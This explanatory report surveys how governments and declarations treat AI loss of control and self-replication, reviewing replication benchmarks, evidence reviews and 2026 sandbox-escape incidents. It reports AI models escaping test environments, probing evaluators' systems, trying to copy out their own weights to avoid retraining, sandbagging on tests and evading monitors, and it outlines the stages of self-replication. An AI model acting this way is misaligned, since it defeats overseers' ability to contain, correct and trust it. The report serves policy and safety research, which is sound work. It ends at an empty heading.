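# How governments treat loss of control and self-replication in national AI safety frameworks

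## What the risks are and which documents address them

A national AI safety framework is the set of laws, codes, standards, guidance and institute mandates a government uses to address the risks of AI. This report counts the European Union as a government. Since 2023, many governments have added to their frameworks the risks that people lose control of an advanced AI system and that such a system copies itself without permission. Some have also added the disruption of work and education. The rules mostly cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which laws usually identify by the amount of computing used to train them. They increasingly also cover AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line.

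### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* provides the nearest thing to an internationally agreed definition of loss of control. It defines the term as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system is operating outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition of this scientific review with technical advice from a panel of government nominees. The published list of nominating governments includes China, the EU and the UK, but not the United States.

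Both conditions have to hold. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment, the isolated computer system in which evaluators run a model, and its operators shut it down the same afternoon. It acted beyond what they had authorised, but stopping it was cheap. That is a control incident. Such incidents do happen: Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite nineteen cases that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. (Engineers often call a test environment a sandbox. A regulatory sandbox is something else, a scheme in which a regulator lets firms try new products under supervision and relaxed rules.)

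Misuse differs from loss of control in that a person wants to do harm, for instance through fraud or a cyberattack, and the AI system does what that person asks. The two can overlap, since somebody might deliberately instruct a system to escape control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free of human restrictions. Misuse would then cause the loss of control, and a law that defines loss of control as an accident would not cover it.

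Loss of control is harder to separate from ordinary malfunction, because Bengio and colleagues list it under "risks from malfunctions", alongside reliability failures such as invented facts. An unreliable system lacks competence at its task, whereas a system that permanently escaped control would have to succeed at several difficult tasks in a row, including hiding its actions from monitors and carrying out long plans despite people's attempts to stop it. Better engineering can therefore make a model more reliable while also bringing it closer to having the abilities that loss of control requires.

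According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require an AI system with the ability to escape human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. They describe the environment by how critical the surrounding systems are (for example, a power grid), what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. The environment is attractive to regulate because a government can do so without settling what goes on inside a model.

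Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, compared several other definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. The EU's code of practice does not necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible, while the *International AI Safety Report* comes close to doing so. US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 with a far broader definition, which covers systems that operate beyond the scope their designers intended. This would arguably include a tax-advice chatbot that writes a poem.

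Stix and colleagues propose a scale instead. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition covers the strict cases and the more damaging bounded ones, while the senators' definition covers everything from deviation up. A drafter who copies the senators' definition will get many reports of trivial events, and Stix and colleagues worry that such false alarms would discredit the concern altogether.

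All of this concerns what researchers call active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back, even though no system resists them.

### Self-replication

Self-replication means that an AI system makes and runs working copies of itself without authorisation. The lack of authorisation is essential to the definition because AI companies routinely run many copies of the same model.

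To copy itself, a system first needs its own weights, the large files of numbers that hold what the model learned in training. It has to get them out of a guarded network unless the developer has published them, in which case anyone can download them. Next, the system needs computers powerful enough to run the copy. It could rent them from a cloud provider, which usually means opening an account, paying, and passing an identity check, or it could break into someone else's. To keep the copy running, somebody or something must then pay the bills, fix faults, and prevent the owner of the hardware from noticing the copy and switching it off. Models could not reliably complete some steps, including identity checks, in the tests that Bengio and colleagues reviewed in early 2026.

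Self-replication and loss of control can each occur without the other. If a system copies itself and operators find and delete every copy within a day, they have had a control incident but have not lost control. A single system that people depend on too heavily to switch off could escape control without copying itself. Copying makes control harder to regain because shutting down one machine is no longer enough.

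A model that is able to replicate itself may not be inclined to do so. Evaluators usually test only the ability, by telling the model to copy itself or by giving it a goal that copying would serve. To replicate unprompted, the model would have to be misaligned, meaning that it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers or users. Bengio and colleagues give an example of how misalignment can arise by accident. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. This process does not make replication likely, but it does mean that developers cannot infer a model's inclinations from their own intentions.

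At the Seoul AI summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight, including through autonomous replication without explicit human approval. Their statement is printed with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Capability and propensity lead to different rules. A duty that starts when a model *can* replicate will burden some developers whose models never would. This is a precautionary approach, which means acting against a serious possible harm before there is proof that it will occur. Waiting until a model *tries* to replicate avoids this burden, but the first attempt may succeed.

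Several frameworks also mention recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human involvement. This would affect control mainly by speeding up AI development. Rules and tests that suit this year's models would have to be updated quickly enough to cover the new models that those models help to build.

### Why work and education are sometimes on the same list

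China's frameworks class both escape from human control and effects on employment as "derivative risks", meaning AI's effects on society at large. International texts have mostly treated the two separately. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists employment and education among the areas of daily life where AI was already in use, and covers "unintended issues of control" in a separate passage on frontier models. At Seoul, ministers put replication under "Safety", retraining of workers under "Innovation", and AI education under "Inclusivity".

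The argument for treating loss of control and job losses separately is that they have different causes and call for different remedies. Loss of control is a failure, whereas job losses can result from AI working as its makers intended. Bengio and colleagues point out that the same applications often both raise productivity and harm workers. Tests before release cannot show how a model will affect workers, because its score on work tasks does not reliably predict changes in wages or employment. Although a developer can secure its model's weights, it can hardly be responsible for a country's retraining policy.

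Still, there are reasons to list runaway systems together with AI's effects on skills and jobs. Passive loss of control depends partly on what happens in offices and schools, because a workforce that has stopped practising a skill cannot easily check or replace the system that took it over. Politics is another reason. Schwab and colleagues observe that for many governments outside the United States and China, getting a fair share of AI's benefits, including skills, is the more pressing half of AI policy. A framework that dealt only with runaway systems would leave out what most of their citizens will notice first. But a joint list risks making duties vague, since nobody can write one instruction that covers both a server and a labour market.

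The phrase "systemic risk" means different things in different documents. In the EU AI Act it means large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice counts loss of control as one such risk. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for labour market effects and the erosion of human autonomy, and put loss of control in a different category.

### Four kinds of document and who can enforce them

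A rule is binding if a regulator or a court can enforce it. Guidance and voluntary commitments are not binding, however firm their language.

California's Senate Bill 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Stix and colleagues note that loss of control is among the "critical safety incidents" these developers must identify, respond to and report, though the law counts it only when it causes death or injury. The state's attorney general can sue developers who do not comply.

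Codes and standards turn a general legal duty into steps that a company can follow and an outsider can check. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, signatories assess and mitigate the risk of loss of control. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, which the European Commission enforces.

Guidance sets out for companies and officials what a government considers good practice. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in 2024, is one example. Nobody can sue or fine a company for departing from it, although regulators may later turn parts of it into binding rules.

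An institute mandate sets out what a public body is for. When the UK launched its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023, the government said in a statement published by UK Parliament that the institute's purpose was to build public-sector capability for safety testing and research. A body with that mandate can report its findings to ministers, developers or the public, but a government needs a regulator with legal powers to block the release of a model.

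Schwab and colleagues examined AI provisions in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, a criterion that excludes the United States and China. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which were risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. The count gives a one-line aspiration the same weight as an article backed by fines, so the 22 percent probably understates what binding law contributes. Even so, almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its results, and no jurisdiction outside the EU placed a binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated.

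### Joint declarations

International declarations supply wording that national frameworks can use and record what a government has publicly accepted, but they are not part of any national framework and no court enforces them. Companies made commitments at Seoul too, where 16 of them promised not to deploy a system whose risks they cannot keep within limits, according to eNCA's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit*. In September 2026, a group of leaders went further in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asking for mandatory testing before deployment and for UN members to explore an international institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

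The Paris Call followed in November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models that covers loss of control, and recognises the value of sharing timely information on "AI control incidents". Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That commitment is fairly specific, but much of the rest is soft. Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and the parties will explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports a French safety group's complaint that the declaration lacks teeth, and notes that it sets no shared risk limits.

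Counts of the signatories differ because the list stayed open. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments. The Dutch version from the following day lists nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. The United States did not sign, though Stanciuc reports that its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Neither the United States nor the UK signed an earlier Paris declaration in February 2025. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that the UK objected to that declaration's lack of "practical clarity" on global governance and its silence on national security, and quotes the US administration's warnings about over-regulation.

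### Chronology

- 1–2 November 2023: 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, agree the Bletchley Declaration.
- 21 May 2024: Ten countries and the EU sign the Seoul Declaration.
- 22 May 2024: Ministers from 27 countries and the EU sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement; China does not.
- 11 February 2025: 58 countries, China among them, sign a declaration on open and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).
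- February 2026: The second *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- 21 September 2026: Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, with the president of the European Commission, issue the Call for Control.
- 29 September 2026: AI executives sign a "morally binding" accord at the White House, the subject of Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).
- 9 November 2026: Governments and companies sign the Paris Call; the United States, China, India, South Korea, Singapore and the EU as a body are not on the list of 10 November.

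## Judging the evidence for the risks

As of December 2026, the evidence is fairly firm for self-replication and weaker for loss of control. Several models can install a working copy of a model on another computer when researchers tell them to and the target is easy to break into. It is much less clear whether any model would do this unprompted, or could keep its copies running while people tried to remove them. Experts also disagree about how likely loss of control is.

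### Tests of self-replication

The first widely noticed result came from Fudan University in Shanghai, where Pan and colleagues reported in December 2024 that two openly downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had copied themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials respectively. A trial counted as a success if a separate copy was running at the end. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 70 percent of the time in a follow-up study. The models already had access to the place where the copy would run, and they did not have to steal their weights, pay for a computer or hide from its owner. The experiments are now mostly of historical interest. They showed that fairly small models could already move large files and start a program, which is the routine part of replication.

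RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that Black and colleagues published in 2025, tests four parts of replication: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, deploying the copy and keeping it running. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent in 15 of the 20 families. These scores don't show that it can do the tasks reliably, because a model gets credit if any one of ten attempts succeeds. A model with a 7 percent chance of success on each attempt would get credit about half the time. Models still struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

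RepliBench also scores each task separately, so no model had to carry out the whole sequence. Errors compound across a sequence, so a model that completed each of four independent stages half the time would complete all four about 6 percent of the time.

In May 2026 Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published a test that combined several stages. They gave an agent a single instruction to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, then install a model there with the software needed to run it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table gives the results for the first target. The rates over all runs count a refusal as a failure.

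| Model | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0% (0 of 85) | 0% |
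| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0% (0 of 25) | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 13% (4 of 31) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models copied Alibaba's Qwen instead of themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish their models' weights. This qualifies the 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, the number most likely to end up in a briefing. Only the Qwen rows show self-replication in the strict sense. The Claude and GPT rows show that those models have most of the skills, but to copy themselves they would first have to get their own weights out of their developer's network, which this experiment did not test.

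The success rate that excludes refusals measures what a model is able to do, while the rate that counts them as failures measures what it does when a user simply asks. For GPT-5.4, counting refusals cuts the rate by more than half.

The main obstacle usually came after the model had broken into the server. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 64 percent of the runs it did not refuse, but the second agent it launched to do the copying found the model files in only 26 percent. Claude Opus 4 usually failed while transferring the weights. Claude Opus 4.5 usually transferred them and started the software, but then could not get the copy to respond. These are ordinary engineering failures, and Opus 4.6 had overcome most of them three months after Opus 4.5 came out.

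Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread without human help from one machine to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. In more systematic trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9 percent at the second step and 6 percent at the third.

The test conditions favoured the agent. Each server had the expensive graphics processors that a large model needs, one simple flaw, and none of the defences that a company would normally run. The researchers also told the agent where to find the servers. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding such machines that are both reachable and vulnerable on the open internet, but they did not test this. The copies also did not have to survive an owner's attempts to remove them.

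A government document could accurately say that some models, when told to, have broken into poorly protected computers in laboratory tests and installed working copies of an AI model. It should not simply say that "AI systems can now replicate autonomously." It should also date the claim, because developers have released stronger models since March 2026, and the success rates in those tests probably understate what the best models could now do under the same conditions.

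### How good the evidence for loss of control is

Replication is only one part of loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses 19 studies to examine eight properties that theorists consider important for loss of control. Its verdict is lukewarm, even though the two lead researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and are not inclined to dismiss the risk.

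Their definition is looser than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. They say control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, even if regaining control would not be costly. They focus on systems that seek power without anyone intending it, and leave out passive loss of control.

Three of the researchers separately scored each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient". They called a study's evidence "speculative" if it received any "insufficient" score. If most of the scores were "proceed with caution", they called the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on which way the results pointed. They used "highly" instead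 of "weakly" only if the study had at least two "reasonable" scores. The researchers then combined the studies on each property.

Six properties came out as weakly plausible:

- agency, the ability to plan and act without supervision;
- goal misgeneralisation, where a model learns a goal that matched the intended one only during training;
- persuasion;
- reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored;
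- self-preservation;
- strategic deception.

Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, came out as weakly implausible. Autonomous replication was speculative.

Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to grade the evidence. They give no probability, so the term doesn't mean "unlikely". Their main criticism is that the experiments were artificial. In one study of self-preservation, for example, the model could protect its goal only by doing something harmful, so it may simply have been solving the problem it was given. No study got the top score for how well its results apply to real use. Perhaps no study of the most dangerous properties can, since a responsible researcher will not release a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads.

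The method has its own weaknesses. Nearly 79 percent of the individual ratings were "proceed with caution", the middle score, which makes a middling verdict almost automatic. The raters agreed unanimously on 60 percent of the scores. When the researchers recalculated the results for a stricter rater, only strategic deception remained weakly plausible. With a more generous rater, deception and agency became highly plausible.

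The verdict on replication is especially easy to overturn because it rests on two studies. The researchers counted the Fudan follow-up as evidence for the risk and RepliBench as evidence against it, but the two hardly contradict each other. The Fudan study tested whether a model could copy itself when little stood in its way, while RepliBench, the UK study, tested many separate obstacles. The 2026 experiments by Air and colleagues came too late for the review. Anyone can score them with the published criteria, and a second positive study would probably raise the rating for replication to "weakly plausible".

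Uuk and colleagues advise governments to keep investing in evaluation, without dismissing the risks or giving in to short-term alarm. They recommend that regulators fund more realistic tests, independent evaluators and incident reporting after release. They prefer tests that observe whether a model deceives over tests that ask it about itself, because a model can answer such questions from memorised text. They also warn against demanding the same standard of proof for every risk, because a hazard with a simple cause is easier to demonstrate than an equally dangerous one that arises only when several properties combine.

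### Predicting failures from smaller tests

Uuk and colleagues declined to combine the eight properties into one estimate, because no validated model says how they interact. A group based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing has proposed one. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues borrow an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct needs a motive, the ability to act on it and weak supervision. They measure these with 29 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, and multiply the averages:

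LoC = M × C × E

M stands for misaligned motive, C for the capability to cause harm and E for the ability to evade monitoring. A model with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 would get their product, 0.096. A very low score on one factor keeps the product low however high the others are, which would not happen with an average. The 13 models tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17, but these scores are not probabilities.

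To test whether the score predicts failure, the researchers built 400 simulated cases. In one, an agent short of memory could shut down a competing program and explain it away as routine. A case counted as a failure only if the agent completed the harmful objective and a second AI model, acting as monitor, missed it. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Predicting which scenarios a model would fail was harder, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.64 in the four groups of scenarios.

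The correlation of 0.84 is useful evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. With 13 models, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and several of the models come from one family, so they are not 13 independent cases. The smaller tests also resemble the outcome they are used to predict. For example, one of the 29 tasks measures whether a model can complete a risky job while hiding it from a monitor, which is close to the definition of failure used in the simulations.

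The scenarios also push models towards the harm. In one published example, the instructions tell the agent to keep a secret copy of malicious code. An agent that does so is following instructions, which is closer to misuse than to a system escaping control. An official could cite the study as evidence that cheap tests can help rank models for closer examination, but not as evidence that a given model is likely to escape.

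A rule that restricts models only by how capable they are would miss differences in how often they fail. In the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, yet GPT-5.2 failed much less often. Further training aimed at one model's worst motives also cut its failure rate from 32 to 25 percent with little loss of general ability, and telling the monitor what to look for brought it down to 22 percent.

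### What the incidents of 2026 add

The October review does not cover the incidents of summer 2026. Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, and the systems they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier. They acknowledge that their findings are a generation behind. The review therefore needs this caveat when it is quoted as the state of knowledge in late 2026.

Meanwhile, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had got into outside systems, and AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people. Unlike the experiments, these incidents involved real targets, and nobody had designed the situations to provoke the behaviour. But there was no comparison group, and the testers' own arrangements sometimes gave the agents the opportunity. The incidents are evidence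 that agents exceed their instructions in practice, but much weaker evidence about whether a system could stay out of control.

On 6 August 2026, the US firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped a cybersecurity test environment developed by AISI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026). A month later, AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) presented the episode as a sign that Chinese models, like American ones, could evade controls.

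InternetUA's *Китайська модель обійшла захист тестового середовища* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, describes a configuration fault that left a Chinese model's test environment connected to the internet. The model reportedly found and read the published solution to its exercise, without hacking any outside system. It went beyond what the testers meant to allow, so this was a control incident, though a mild one. The more immediate damage was to the test, which could no longer show whether the model could solve the problem itself.

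A case from AISI's own testing is more worrying. AISI had accidentally given a model a cybersecurity task that was impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Here too the behaviour served the task the model had been given, and there was no sign of a wider plan. An official summarising such a case should state what boundary was in place, whether the model broke through it or found it open, and what it did on the other side, because the word "escaped" does not specify any of this.

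### Why experts disagree about likelihood

Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others think it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. Much of the disagreement is about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will behave in ways that undermine control, and how people will deploy them.

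Better tests of current models can narrow the disagreement but cannot end it, because the people who worry most rely on a theoretical argument. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and has more resources, so a capable enough system might resist shutdown whatever it was built to do. Uuk and colleagues point out that weak results from today's models do not refute this, because the behaviour may appear only in more capable ones. That is fair, but it also means that reassuring results can never be strong evidence against the argument.

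Sceptics also have a reasonable objection to the experiments. In 2025, Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI scheming with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into what their animals did. A model that writes about wanting to survive may be reproducing a familiar story. This objection is strong when the evidence is a transcript of a model talking about escape, but it has little force when the evidence is a record of a model breaking into a server, because the damage is the same whatever explains the behaviour.

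Averaging the experts' probabilities would hide their disagreement and the assumptions about future systems behind it. A framework can state both, so that officials can revise the text when an assumption turns out to be wrong.

### Mistaking ability for inclination

Most replication tests tell the model to replicate, so a high score doesn't show whether it would try to without being told. Air and colleagues cite AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) for a rise in measured self-replication capability from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but AISI saw no spontaneous attempts to replicate in the same evaluations.

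Some experiments test whether a model is inclined to escape its developer's control, but their results depend heavily on the set-up. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, the model tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, against 0.5 percent in the comparison condition. Quoting only one of these figures in a briefing would mislead readers.

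Pressure to replicate can also come from an ordinary job. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that more than half of the models they tested attempted to replicate when they had access to a group of servers and were under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher version, in which an automated process keeps shutting down the services that the agent has deployed. An agent in such a test might copy itself to keep the service running. Such copying is still a risk, since companies will give agents jobs like that, but it does not require any general drive to survive. A limit on how many servers an agent can start may be enough to address it.

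A model that shows no inclination to replicate itself may not stay that way. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can retrain it to remove its tendency to refuse. A finding that the original version never tried to replicate is therefore weak evidence about the versions in circulation a month later.

### Mistaking good behaviour in a test for safety

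A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only during tests, or hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Newer evidence points against the review's verdict that situational awareness was weakly implausible, which would have made this a minor worry. In December 2026, the UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

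The 96 percent figure shows that evaluators can no longer assume a model doesn't suspect it is being tested. It does not show that the model can tell a test from real use, because a model that also suspected a test in real use would score just as high. Nor does it show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. However, according to a Chinese news report on the same research, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI did find that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

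Recognising monitoring and evading it are separate abilities, and so far the first is far more common. On the tasks used by Huang and colleagues, most models could recognise monitoring, but few did much to evade it. The models averaged 0.71 for situational awareness, 0.18 for sandbagging and 0.21 for sabotaging a monitor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the more aware models but seldom acted against the monitor.

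Officials now have reason to treat the two kinds of test result differently. A model that demonstrates a dangerous ability has that ability, even if it suspected it was being tested. If a model behaves well or fails at something dangerous, the result is only as good as the evidence that it would have done the same outside the test. Before using such a result to justify approving a model, a government should ask how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and whether it behaved differently when it did.

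Huang and colleagues look for sandbagging by giving a model the same questions under two prompts, one indicating an evaluation and the other ordinary use, and comparing the scores. A large gap is a clear warning, but a small gap is harder to interpret because a model that treats both prompts as likely tests may behave the same way under each.

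## Deciding whether to act before harm is shown

Nobody can defensibly estimate the yearly chance that people lose control of an AI system, and if they did, they might never regain it. Governments still have to decide what to do without that estimate, and leaving things as they are is one of the choices.

Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave a country unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) responds to this "evidence dilemma". Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a frontier model safety bill.

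The usual tools of government planning fit this problem badly. Risk registers rank threats by likelihood and impact, but *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) points out that discussions of risk regulation are often about uncertainty, where no estimate of likelihood exists. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) reports that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Some forecasts now put severe AI risks well above that likelihood, but the two-year limit could still exclude them.

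### The precautionary principle

Environmental regulators faced the same problem decades earlier with chemicals and pollutants whose effects might take years to appear. They responded with the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form.

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under it, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. A government can still decline to act because it thinks the threat is minor or the measure is poor value.

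The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity, so the public does not have to show that it is dangerous. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, which the Science and Environmental Health Network uses as its definition, takes this form. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) gives a more exact version, in which regulation applies by default when an activity poses a serious threat to health or the environment, even if scientists do not fully understand the threat, and the proponent has to overcome that default. US drug approval already works this way.

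For AI, the weak form would let a government require developers to guard their models' weights before any model had copied its own weights without authorization. The strong form would bar a developer from releasing a frontier model until it had shown that the model would not escape control. AI developers have no equivalent of the clinical trials that drug regulators accept, because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. The strong form, if applied literally, could therefore amount to a ban on new frontier models until the science of testing improves. Some people would welcome such a ban, but drafters should not impose one unintentionally.

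### The European Commission's conditions

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives the most practical guidance on using the principle. It covers the environment and human, animal and plant health, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

Officials must first identify a potentially harmful effect and evaluate the available science. They may invoke the principle only if the risk remains too uncertain to determine. Loss of control arguably qualifies, since researchers have described the harm and reviewed the evidence, with inconclusive results. The Commission also wanted officials to consider credible minority opinion among scientists, which matters for AI because experts are so divided.

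Any measure should then meet six conditions:

- It is proportional to the level of protection the government has chosen. A total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response.
- It treats comparable situations alike.
- It is consistent with measures in similar fields where the science is complete.
- It follows an examination of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting.
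- Officials review it as new scientific data arrive.
- It can make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence.

The first condition leaves the hardest decision to politicians, who must choose the level of protection before anyone can judge whether a measure is proportional to it. In the review condition, the Commission tied a measure's provisional status to the progress of knowledge and set no fixed expiry date. A provisional measure on AI could therefore become permanent if researchers can never responsibly run the experiment that would settle whether a model could stay out of control. A drafter can avoid this by also setting a date on which the measure lapses unless the government renews it.

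The Commission counted funding research and informing the public as precautionary measures, so precaution in this sense does not require restriction. It also accepted that deciding to do nothing can be a legitimate response.

### Waiting, capability triggers and information

A government that waits for evidence usually makes the regulator prove harm first. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. Sachs (2011) argues that this burden crippled chemical regulation and left the country without basic toxicity data for most chemicals in everyday products.

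While a government waits for evidence of harm before making new rules, courts can still apply existing laws. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It copied itself out of his control and reached 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. A court convicted him under a 1986 computer crime law. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that the conviction did not fix the security flaws the program had exploited, and that many of them persisted as the internet grew into a commercial network.

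A capability trigger is a rule that tightens when a model reaches a stated ability. For example, if a model can install working copies of itself on well-defended computers, its developer must keep it off the open internet. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* describes evaluations under such "if-then commitments" as tripwires rather than forecasts, since the government does not have to predict when a model will reach the ability. Developers have adopted these commitments voluntarily, but a government can write them into law, provided that it also has the means to respond when a model reaches the stated ability.

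The difficulty is choosing what to measure. A developer can estimate training compute before training, but compute predicts danger poorly. Test results are a more direct measure of danger but are available only after training, and the number of users is known only after release. Bommasani and colleagues would use compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find models that need closer review. They also want outsiders to be able to check the measurement, because companies might all exempt themselves if they could decide whether a rule covers them.

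A trigger also needs a rule for unclear test results. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Those safeguards were meant to prevent help with weapons, but the same approach suits loss-of-control risks. If a safeguard applies only once a test proves that a model has a dangerous ability, the model can avoid the safeguard by deliberately underperforming on the test, which is known as sandbagging.

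The third alternative is to start with measures that produce information. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that developers publish their safety and security practices, and that the law protect independent researchers who test models and employees who report dangers. They also want a system for reporting harmful events. Reporting would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, and the list of harms covered would start short and grow as regulators learn. Much of this resembles what US state laws now require.

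Information measures appeal to people who disagree about the risk, since both sides can expect the results to support them. They can be expensive, though. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that mandatory reporting of cyber incidents in the US will cost billions of dollars over ten years. Reporting requirements also don't prevent incidents by themselves. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe cases of loss of control, nobody may be able to detect the incident, trace its cause or recover from it.

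These approaches can be combined, and one useful kind of measure doesn't fit neatly into any of them. Stix and colleagues propose giving an AI system only the access and permissions its task requires. This is an old principle of computer security, and it can be applied without estimating how likely the system is to misbehave.

### A break-even example

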